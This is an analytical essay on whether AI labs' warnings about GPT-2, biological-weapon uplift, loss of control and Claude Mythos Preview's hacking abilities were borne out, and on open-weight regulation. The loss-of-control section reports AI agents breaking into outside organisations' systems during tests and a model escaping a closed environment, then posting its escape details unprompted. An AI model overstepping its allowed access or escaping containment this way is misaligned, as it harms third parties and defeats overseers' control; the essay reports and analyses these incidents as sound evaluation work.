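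Outsiders disagreed about the decision from the start. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for releasing the model, though its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered comparisons between GPT-2 and Photoshop by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The engineer Chip Huyen thought that the staged release achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

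Huyen seems to have been right about replication. By August, Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times the size of the original. But nobody had yet published a model of GPT-2's full size, partly because other research groups had copied OpenAI's caution. The delay may therefore have kept such models from the public for a few months, though it is hard to find any harm this prevented.

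GPT-2 is a fair example of excessive caution but a poor example of a confident prediction that failed. It is also weak evidence of profiteering, because OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced the model and eventually gave it away. OpenAI benefited from the attention, and Karen Hao reports that a demonstration of an enlarged GPT-2 in April 2019 helped persuade Bill Gates to support Microsoft's investment in the company. By her account, Gates wanted a model that could digest books and help with research, so he was probably impressed by the model's ability, not the warning.

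### Biological weapons

Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a more serious warning, with a time frame. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to learn whether AI could supply the steps towards a biological weapon that people cannot find in textbooks or through Google. The models of July 2023 filled in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that in two to three years, without appropriate safeguards, there would be "a substantial risk" of models filling in all the missing steps, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale attack.

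The warning therefore covers models from about July 2025 to July 2026. Amodei did not say how large a substantial risk was, and he did not predict an attack. As quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*, his spoken remarks left out the condition about safeguards. Someone who heard only those remarks could reasonably have expected dangerous products on the market by 2026. The written version described what a model without safeguards could do, which the public cannot observe if the safeguards work.

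In May 2025, shortly before that period began, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. Opus 4 remained on general sale. The safeguards targeted extended help with weapons, so they affected far fewer users than the near-total block on biology in Fable 5 a year later.

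Anthropic's evidence at the time came mostly from written work. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group could use basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. People who used Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than the internet-only group. A similar 2023 experiment by other researchers had found no significant difference between plans made with and without an LLM.

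A good plan does not give anyone the practical skill to carry it out. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in a real laboratory, with eight people and fairly basic procedures. The people who used Claude had no measurable advantage, but even those without it did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many had thought. It added that it would worry less about inexperienced attackers if laboratory work turned out to be too hard for any novice.

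A randomized trial published in 2026 tested this on a larger scale. In it, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with the internet alone. Only 5.2 percent of the AI group (about four people) completed the core task, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group (about five).

With so few successes, the trial can rule out a very large benefit but not a moderate one. A rough calculation suggests that if AI doubled the success rate, a trial of this size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. The trial gives stronger evidence that the work is difficult, since about 94 percent of participants failed whatever help they had. By the standard Anthropic set in 2025, that difficulty is a reason to worry less about novices. It also counts against the more alarming reading of Amodei's testimony, at least for the first models in his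 time frame.

The result does not show how much AI could help an expert. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has a 50 percent chance of completing each. If AI raises the chance on one step to 80 percent, the novice's chance of completing all ten goes from about 0.1 percent to 0.16 percent, a change that no trial of 153 people could detect. Suppose an expert has a 95 percent chance on nine of the steps and a 20 percent chance on the tenth, which lies outside her field. If AI raises that one step to 80 percent, her chance of completing the project rises from about 13 percent to 50 percent. The figures are invented, but they show how advice that barely helps a novice can greatly help an expert. A real expert might also get that advice from a colleague or a scientific paper, in which case AI would add little.

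In June 2026, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The finding came within the three years Amodei had given, but it does not quite confirm his forecast, because he had warned that AI would widen the range of people who could attempt an attack, and well-resourced groups were already the most likely to succeed. No comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models had appeared by October.

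### Loss of control

Most warnings that people might lose control of AI give no date or a distant one. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei called the threat to humanity "at least potentially real" and described it as long-term. By September 2026, the warnings had become more specific. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left Anthropic, said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment agreed that the fear was sincere and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 percent.

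According to Boston 25 News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Amodei warned days later that a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) could be able to take control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies put more time into safeguards. That puts the danger between March and September 2027, so it is too early to say whether he was right.

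A more modest fear has already come true. In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic revealed that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. Meta reported a similar case in early August. An earlier sign came in April, when Anthropic published its tests of Mythos Preview. Testers had asked an early version to escape from a closed environment and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its escape on public websites without being asked.

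Czerniawski sees the summer's incidents as security failures in testing that companies can fix. Anthropic had misconfigured its test environments, which let models reach the internet. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off certain guardrails in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. He recommends better isolation, tighter access and closer monitoring, and denies that the incidents justify slowing the whole industry. He also accepts that Anthropic's later assessment found reckless behaviour, including reasoning that leaned towards justifying harmful actions.

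A misconfigured test explains how a model could reach the internet, but not why it then broke into someone else's systems. If testers had told the model to attack a practice target and it mistook a real company for part of the exercise, it was following instructions badly. It would be more worrying if the model had evidence that the target was real and carried on anyway. Anthropic's findings from its models' reasoning suggest that this happened in at least some cases.

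The warnings were also partly about poor security. Within a few months, several leading developers failed to contain a capable agent, which hardly refutes the fear that this would happen. But human extinction would require much more than an unauthorised break-in. An agent would have to pursue harmful aims over a long period, stop people from shutting it down and gain enough power to overwhelm them. The public accounts of these incidents do not show an agent doing this.

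The companies could learn more by repairing the test environments, turning the guardrails back on and repeating the tests. If the agents then almost never tried to enter outside systems, Czerniawski's explanation would look sufficient. If they kept trying and only the repaired barriers stopped them, better engineering would have blocked the attempts without removing the agents' tendency to make them.

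### Judging a precaution by its outcome

When a company limits access to a model and no harm follows, defenders of the limit tend to assume it worked, while critics tend to assume the danger was small. The absence of harm alone does little to support either explanation.

For example, suppose an observer thinks a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, it has a 60 percent chance of causing a visible disaster within a year when anyone can use it, but only a 5 percent chance under restricted access. A harmless model never causes one. After a year without a disaster, the observer should lower the estimated probability of danger from 50 percent to about 49 percent if access was restricted, or to about 29 percent if it was open.

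The later history of GPT-2 is better evidence of how dangerous it was than its first nine months, because the lack of obvious harm once anyone could download the full model suggested that the danger had been small. Staged release can also provide such evidence before the full model is out, since the effects of each version help show whether fears about the next are justified. OpenAI said in August 2019 that misuse of the version it had just released could change its plans for the full model, but it did not say how much misuse would be enough. Staged release also depends on keeping the unreleased stages secure. According to Solaiman, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on its own servers, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

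If other companies' open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four to seven months, anyone has probably been able to download models roughly as capable as Opus 4 since late 2025. A rise in serious attempts to make biological weapons with those models would suggest that Anthropic's precautions were worthwhile. No rise would be weaker evidence that the precautions were unnecessary, because few people attempt such attacks at any time and the gap may differ in biology.

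Blocked requests can also help show whether a limit did any good, if someone studies what would have happened without the block. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had stopped people from using its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. The disclosure shows that the safeguards had something to block, but not that the research would have succeeded. Trusted outside experts could give a sample of the blocked requests to a model without safeguards and judge whether its answers would have removed a real obstacle. If the answers were useless or freely available elsewhere, the danger was small. If they solved problems that had been holding a capable group back, the limit probably did some good.

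Such tests are more convincing if the company commits itself beforehand. Before restricting a model, it could record how likely it thinks serious harm would be by a given date without the restriction, and which results would lead it to lift the restriction. An outside body could hold any details too sensitive to publish. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release, partly so that auditors need not fear losing access if they report something unflattering. The same board could keep the company's forecasts and publish them once their dates have passed.

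Before the results of the large laboratory trial came out, Anthropic said what would make it less worried about novices. It also said in advance that it might remove Opus 4's extra protections. But it gave no probability for the danger and set no date for deciding whether the model had needed those protections.

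## Claude Mythos Preview: was the danger overstated?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it considered the model too good at breaking into software. Within weeks, security companies, volunteer programmers and a British government institute had tested that claim and published their results. The results seem to contradict one another, partly because they concern two different skills. Finding a vulnerability means noticing a software flaw that someone could misuse. Building an exploit means writing code that takes advantage of the flaw, for instance to seize control of a computer. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can often fix a flaw without an exploit. A working exploit does, however, prove that the flaw is real.

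### The launch

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the line of code containing it five million times without catching it.

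Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners in Project Glasswing: the bank JPMorganChase, the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Broadcom, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits probably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, because it valued them at customer prices. Several partners had reasons to praise the model, since Amazon and Google were large shareholders in Anthropic, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products.

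Anthropic's technical staff explained the restriction the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They compared the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge amounts of random input to see if it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues expected AI to favour defenders in the long run too, since a company can use it to fix code before releasing it, but thought attackers might gain more in the meantime if labs released such models carelessly. The restriction was meant to let defenders repair the most important software before similar models became widely available.

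Anthropic did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous outputs. It did so two months later with Fable 5.

Outsiders could check little of this at first. Developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws, and publishing details of the others would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the findings it withheld, so that it could later prove it had them in April. It also hired security experts to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89 percent of them the experts gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this that the model had found more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones. But Anthropic sent the flaws with the highest ratings for review, so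 the 198 reports were not a random sample.

Sam Altman, who ran Anthropic's main competitor, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". The security expert Bruce Schneier also dismissed the announcement as marketing. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises claims about AI, pointed to an experiment by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. Schneier was an adviser to AISLE.

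### Could cheaper models find the same flaws?

AISLE's founder, Fort, described the experiment in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* within days of the launch. His team took two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, one each in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. They cut out the faulty functions, which were short pieces of much larger programs, and gave them to eight models with some context. The prompt for the OpenBSD flaw also hinted at the kind of arithmetic involved. Each model got one attempt and could not run any code.

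All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost only 11 cents per million tokens (chunks of text a little shorter than a word). Only one fully explained the subtler OpenBSD flaw, though another came close. Fort concluded that finding flaws depends more on the system around a model, which chooses the code to examine and checks the answers, than on the model itself. AISLE sells such a system. People who cited his results often left out his caveat that the experiment did not show that cheap models could find the flaws by themselves in a whole program, or turn them into working attacks.

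After publication, a reader noticed that one of the cheap models still reported a flaw when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort's team then gave six models the faulty and repaired versions, three times each. Every model caught the flaw every time, but in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code, the models wrongly called it unsafe. So many false alarms make the models much less useful than the first result suggests. Someone using one to search a thousand functions, only one of them faulty, might have to check hundreds of reports to find the real flaw. The false alarm rate would probably be lower for ordinary code that looked less like a known flaw.

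Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried something closer to Anthropic's method. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes a test of five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus. Semgrep first gave them the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find the vulnerability, then gave them only the faulty function. Each model had eight attempts at each task.

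| Test | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Fort: one function, with context or hints | All eight models recognised it | One of eight models fully explained it |
| Semgrep: one function, without hints | Three of five models identified it every time | Three of five models explained it fully, once each in eight attempts |
| Semgrep: whole file, without hints | No fully correct answer | No fully correct answer |

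The models did worse as they had to do more of the search themselves, so AISLE's first experiment had removed much of the difficulty. But Semgrep did not test Mythos Preview, and eight attempts are few. An older model with a 5 percent chance of finding the OpenBSD flaw in each attempt would miss it in all eight about two times in three. Anthropic found the flaw in a search of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. Those runs were spread over many files, so nobody outside the company knows how many attempts Mythos Preview needed on the file containing the flaw.

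AISLE's *System Over Model* also answers the objection that AISLE had chosen the code by hand. It reports that a simple scanning program found the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests without a hand-picked excerpt, using models as small as the cheapest in the first experiment. AISLE did not claim the same for the OpenBSD flaw. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort later compared public records of FreeBSD flaws and counted three for AISLE and three for Anthropic in the same release cycle, after developers had repaired the showcased ones.

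Another security company, Vidoc Security, did similar work. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* argued that public models already had the abilities Anthropic wanted to restrict, so defenders should prepare for attackers to have them. This is a strong argument against restricting the search for easier flaws, because withholding Mythos Preview would add little protection there. The argument is weaker for flaws like the one in OpenBSD, and it does not settle anything about exploits.

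### One flaw in curl

The best-known test on real software was a scan of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of phones, cars and televisions. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, accepted an offer of access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. After weeks of delay, someone else with access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him. The report arrived on 6 May and claimed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

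Stenberg and his colleagues confirmed one of the five and rated it low in severity. They judged three to be false alarms and the fifth an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier AI tools, which had already led to two to three hundred fixes in curl. But he added that AI tools in general were far better at finding flaws than traditional code scanners, and that he could judge Mythos only by what it had found in one program.

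Defenders of Mythos replied that curl was an unusually hard target. Programmers had rewritten its average line about four times and had already used several AI scanners to find and fix the easier flaws. The fact that Mythos found little in curl is therefore weak evidence that it would find little in other programs.

However, curl still had many flaws. SecurityWeek reported that its next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. AISLE (2026), whose researchers searched the code after the Mythos scan, reported that its system had found six of the 18. Two more releases, which Stenberg described in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), brought the number fixed since May to 49. The last, in October, fixed curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. Some of the 49 may have entered the code after the Mythos scan, but the scan evidently missed many that were already there.

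AISLE's success is not a fair measure of the two models, because its system can use several models and curl's developers had been using it since February. Many other people had started searching curl after Stenberg's post, with different tools and more time. In a fair comparison, Mythos Preview and its competitors would have the same version of the code, the same budget and equally good software for managing the search. Even so, the curl scan is good evidence that Mythos Preview could miss flaws that people with other tools would soon find.

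A later test produced a similar result. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* described an Anthropic service that scans open-source software. He noted that Anthropic did not seem to say officially which model it ran on. The service sent curl 45 vulnerability reports, rating one medium severity and the rest low. The developers accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about.

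Stenberg thought the reports were high quality but labeled bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily. The curl project had also become stricter about what it counted as a vulnerability, which explains some of the disagreement. The result is still a reason for caution about Anthropic's claim of thousands of serious flaws, because developers who know a program may consider a flaw less serious than reviewers who don't.

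### Hundreds of flaws in Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a very different experience. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits Mythos Preview and other AI models with helping to find an unprecedented number of security bugs. A few months earlier, AI-written bug reports had been a nuisance to open-source projects, because a plausible report took seconds to produce and much longer to disprove.

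Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. AppSec Adventures' *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), a summary of Mozilla's post, attributes 271 of these to Mythos Preview and the rest to outside reports, other models, fuzzing and people reading the code. Mozilla's developers rated 180 of the 271 high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to daily.dev's summary under the same title.

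Mozilla's own developers accepted and repaired these bugs, so the figures cannot simply be publicity from Anthropic. The figures are weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at finding flaws. Mozilla had built a system that searched many parts of the code at once and handled each bug from discovery to repair, and had first used it with Claude Opus 4.6. A better system and a larger search would both have increased the number of bugs found, whichever model Mozilla used. Carlini and colleagues had also sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, and all of them were genuine.

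Firefox is also a much larger and more complicated program than curl, so it may have had more flaws to find. To separate the model's contribution from Mozilla's, someone would have to run Opus 4.6 again on the version of Firefox that Mythos Preview searched, with the improved system and the same budget.

### Building exploits

The case for withholding Mythos Preview rested more on its ability to build exploits than on its ability to find flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) says Anthropic's testers were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. A writer at Semgrep likewise judged, in *Mythos*, that the model's biggest advance was in building exploits. AISLE's experiments did not test whether models could do this. Fort's team asked models how they would exploit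 the FreeBSD flaw, and several suggested plausible approaches, but nobody checked whether these worked.

Anthropic's best-known evidence comes from a test on Firefox. Anthropic asked models to build exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had already fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

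The figure of 181 makes the model sound more versatile than it was. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that full success fell from 72 percent to 4.4 percent when the testers removed two known bugs, so Mythos Preview had mostly exploited the same two weaknesses repeatedly. The result was still worrying, because an attacker needs only one weakness that works, but it did not show that the model could exploit most of the flaws it encountered. Even 4.4 percent is several times the success rate of Opus 4.6, which had both easy bugs available. The test also left out much of the protection a real user has. AppSec Adventures reports that the models could not get past Firefox's layered defences.

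In a broader test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 starting points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused. Mythos Preview gained complete control of ten fully updated programs. Two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, never did. That is a low success rate for Mythos Preview, but a well-funded attacker can afford thousands of runs. Since the ten programs were different from one another, the result cannot depend on a couple of convenient bugs, as the Firefox result largely did.

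### The early version and the April version

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports on an independent April evaluation of Mythos Preview by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found the model better at hacking than earlier models but unable to attack well-defended networks reliably without human help. Critics could cite this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger.

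However, AISI had tested an early version. The version Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners on 7 April was considerably stronger, and AISI reported on a newer version in May. AISI tested the newer version on two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an AI agent has to find a series of weaknesses and exploit them in turn to reach a goal. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. The first range simulates a company network that nobody is defending, so completing it does not show that the model could break into a company with alert security staff.

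The two versions also explain much of the disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the public could use. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on several tests and that its release had not led to a wave of serious attacks. Some of those comparisons used the early version of Mythos. Others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum, so a large difference in ability could produce only a small difference in scores.

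In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined public results from about fifteen sets of tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into a single index. Scores on the index had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

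If the earlier trend had continued, a model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared in about November 2026, with a range of July 2026 to May 2027. Much of the lead came from four sets of tests, one designed by Anthropic and another by AISI. One of the others, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Mythos Preview gained full control in 16 to 18 cases, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run.

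Epoch AI found it harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws rose to 142 percent above its 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. The increase suggests a much better model, but spending also rose. Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI had its own security programme, Daybreak.

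Epoch AI's data show that companies found many more flaws, but not how many an older model would have found with the same money. Suppose an organisation spent $10,000 a month searching its code in 2025 and found ten serious flaws a month. In April 2026 it spends $40,000 of free credits and finds thirty. The number of flaws has tripled, but the spending per flaw has risen from $1,000 to $1,333. These totals fit either of two explanations: the new model is worse than the old one, or it is better at a job that has become harder because the easy flaws are gone.

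Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That advantage could be large when people have to check every report. If each check takes an hour, an engineer spends two hours per real flaw with a model that is right half the time, and twenty hours with one that is right one time in twenty.

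The evidence supports Anthropic's claim about building exploits. Both its own tests and outside ones show a large jump, though the early version and the two easy Firefox bugs led people to understate or overstate it. The claim about finding flaws is true in the sense that Mythos Preview found a great many, including some that people had missed for decades. But Anthropic overstated this part of the warning by giving the impression that the work took an exceptional model. Earlier models could do much of it with good supporting software, and the curl scan shows that people using other tools could find things Mythos had missed.

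### OpenAI restricts Astra

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and that only a small group of testers would be able to use the model's full hacking abilities. It began releasing Astra two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access to the model's hacking abilities through Daybreak.

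Anthropic withheld all of Mythos Preview from the public in April, including its ability to write code or answer ordinary questions. OpenAI blocked Astra's dangerous abilities and sold the rest, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 in June. This approach withholds less from the public, but it depends on working safeguards, which Anthropic said in April it still had to develop.

Altman's company had therefore adopted a version of the practice behind what he had called fear-based marketing. This does not prove that his earlier criticism was wrong. Astra was a newer model, and OpenAI may have had better evidence of danger in September than Anthropic had in April. OpenAI could also have been copying a successful marketing tactic. But OpenAI's restriction makes it harder to attribute Anthropic's decision to effective altruism, since Altman had clashed with directors tied to the movement and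 still reached a similar decision.

### Did the delay help defenders?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview to give defenders time, so the restriction should be judged partly by how they used that time. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reports that about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join. In October it introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for, each including its most capable models.

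Finding a flaw protects nobody until a developer fixes it and users install the fix. The best example of quick repair is Firefox, in which Mozilla had fixed hundreds of bugs by the end of April. Smaller projects struggled. By late May, curl was receiving more than one security report a day, twice the 2025 rate, and Stenberg wrote that his wife had become concerned about his working hours. He and his colleagues stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover. Most of curl's reports came from researchers using other AI tools, so withholding Mythos Preview did little to reduce the workload, though a public release might have increased it.

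Installing repairs can also be slow. In 2026 a large American power company asked Stenberg to update a copy of curl's code on its Windows computers because a scan had shown that it contained known flaws. He could not, because another company's program had installed that copy and only that company could safely replace it. Thousands of Windows programs use curl's code in this way. A repair can even increase the danger to people who have not installed it, because attackers can study what changed. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could write exploits for known flaws in software that users had not yet updated.

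The head start was also short. Fable 5 went on public sale 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, while Anthropic allowed up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. Many developers could still have been working on repairs when the public gained access to a more capable model. Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to prevent people from using it to exploit flaws that had not yet been fixed.

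No public evidence shows how many attacks the delay prevented. Estimating that would require knowing how often criminals tried to use flaws that Glasswing partners had already fixed, and whether they could have found those flaws with Mythos Preview. A simpler test would be to sample the 10,000 flaws and record when each developer released a fix and when most users installed it. If most of the important fixes reached users before comparable models became public, the delay probably helped. If most arrived later, the delay gave the public little protection, even though the partners learned of many flaws.

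Anthropic's choice of partners may also have made the delay less useful. Large companies could use the model directly and had staff to act on the results. Stenberg, whose software curl runs on billions of devices, never got direct access and received only one report, a month after the launch. Anthropic gave open-source groups $4 million, far less than its $100 million in credits, but those groups needed engineers to fix flaws at least as much as they needed another way to find them. Stenberg wanted companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

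The case for restricting Mythos Preview is therefore strongest for its ability to build exploits. In April, Anthropic had evidence of a large advance that attackers could use at once, and it did not yet have safeguards that could block that use. It kept the model from the public for only two months before selling a successor. A short delay was a reasonable precaution on that evidence, even if nobody can show how much harm it prevented. There was less reason to restrict the ability to find flaws, because attackers could already use other models for much of that work and many defenders had to go without a useful tool. If Anthropic had been able to separate the two abilities in April, it could have let the public search for flaws and kept exploit building for approved defenders. But defenders use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, and those without that check would have to deal with more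 false alarms.

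## Open models, licensing and a slower pace: rules that bind competitors

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, it limited its own product. Over the following months, its chief executive asked Congress for laws that would limit every frontier lab and declined to join hundreds of companies in defending open-weight models. A company can easily tolerate a strict law if its competitors find it harder to obey. These positions are therefore a better place to look for regulatory capture than the Mythos launch, although each would burden different companies.

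### An open letter without Anthropic

In July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model called Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs accused of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). On 24 July a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter urging the government not to restrict open weights.

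The letter appears in full in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers and for public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and they asked officials to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They admitted that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also wanted officials to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use to improve their own models, from unlawful copying.

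More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both mostly sell closed models. OpenAI's signature was surprising because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described it and Anthropic as sharing a position that same week. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) calls Anthropic the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

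Eight of Anthropic's eleven launch partners in Project Glasswing signed, including Amazon and Google, two of its largest shareholders. These companies had early access to Mythos Preview and good reason to stay on friendly terms with Anthropic, but their experience with the model did not persuade them that open weights were too dangerous to defend.

The signatories had interests of their own, and Fortune (2026) asked whether their support for Chinese models was genuine. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that builds open models, wrote that the companies missing from the letter were more interesting than those that signed it, according to The Next Web. Another critic quoted there attributed Anthropic's absence to its business strategy. Anthropic does sell access to closed models, so a free model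 of similar quality threatens its revenue more directly than Nvidia's.

### Amodei's answer

Amodei replied in a post that Anthropic published on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He thought that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not address his main fears, because an authoritarian government could still train a powerful model in secret and give it only to its army, and the restriction would probably not affect terrorists. He acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

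He also proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He refused to sign because he doubted the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared it would help attackers more, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

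Amodei's rejection of a ban counts against the simplest version of the charge. A ban would have removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market, and officials were apparently considering one at the time. But limits on chips and distillation would also hold back Chinese competitors, so he was hardly arguing against his company's interests. He estimated that distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of the best American ones. If so, stopping it would give American labs more time to charge high prices.

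Amodei and the signatories agree that the law should deal with unlawful distillation through targeted measures, but they could still disagree about what is unlawful. If the law treated every breach of Anthropic's ban on using Claude to develop competing models as theft, it would stop Chinese labs that use thousands of fake accounts, but also an American start-up that trains a small model on a few thousand purchased answers.

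### Would the same test treat open and closed models alike?

A testing requirement that covers every capable model could be far harder for open models to meet, depending on the details. Suppose two companies train models that are equally good at breaking into computers. The first keeps its model on its own servers, where safeguard classifiers block dangerous requests. The second publishes the weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the model's training to refuse and run it without a classifier. If the regulator asks whether attackers could use each model after release, the first might pass while the second fails. Hiring more staff would not solve the second company's problem, because the safeguards it needs work only on servers it controls.

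Rules like this could cap the capability of open models without mentioning open weights. Closed models could keep improving behind better safeguards, and the gap between them and open models would grow.

The unequal treatment would be fair if it matched a real difference in harm. Closed models have the advantage that their developers can watch for abuse and withdraw a model, but their safeguards can fail too, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its analysis of Anthropic's position, points out that open models remain important for work with sensitive data and for authorised security testing. It recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. A regulator who followed this advice would also have to check whether a comparable model was already free to download, because blocking another would then add little protection.

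If only American developers had to pass tests before releasing open models, criminals could download a Chinese model while the American equivalent stayed unpublished. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective and that even the Chinese government would need to take part. He thinks China might cooperate against AI-assisted biological weapons because it would also be a victim of them. Without a global agreement, a strict test for American open models would be easier to justify as protecting closed labs than as protecting the public.

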